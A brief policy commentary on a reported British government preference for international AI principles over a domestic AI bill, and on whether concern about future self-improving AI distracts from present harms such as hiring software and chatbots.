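Britain may be slower to regulate AI at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. If the bill would have covered hiring software or chatbots, people who want such rules will have to wait while diplomats discuss machines that improve themselves. Concern about future AI would then be a distraction from present harms, unless the government had other reasons for the delay.
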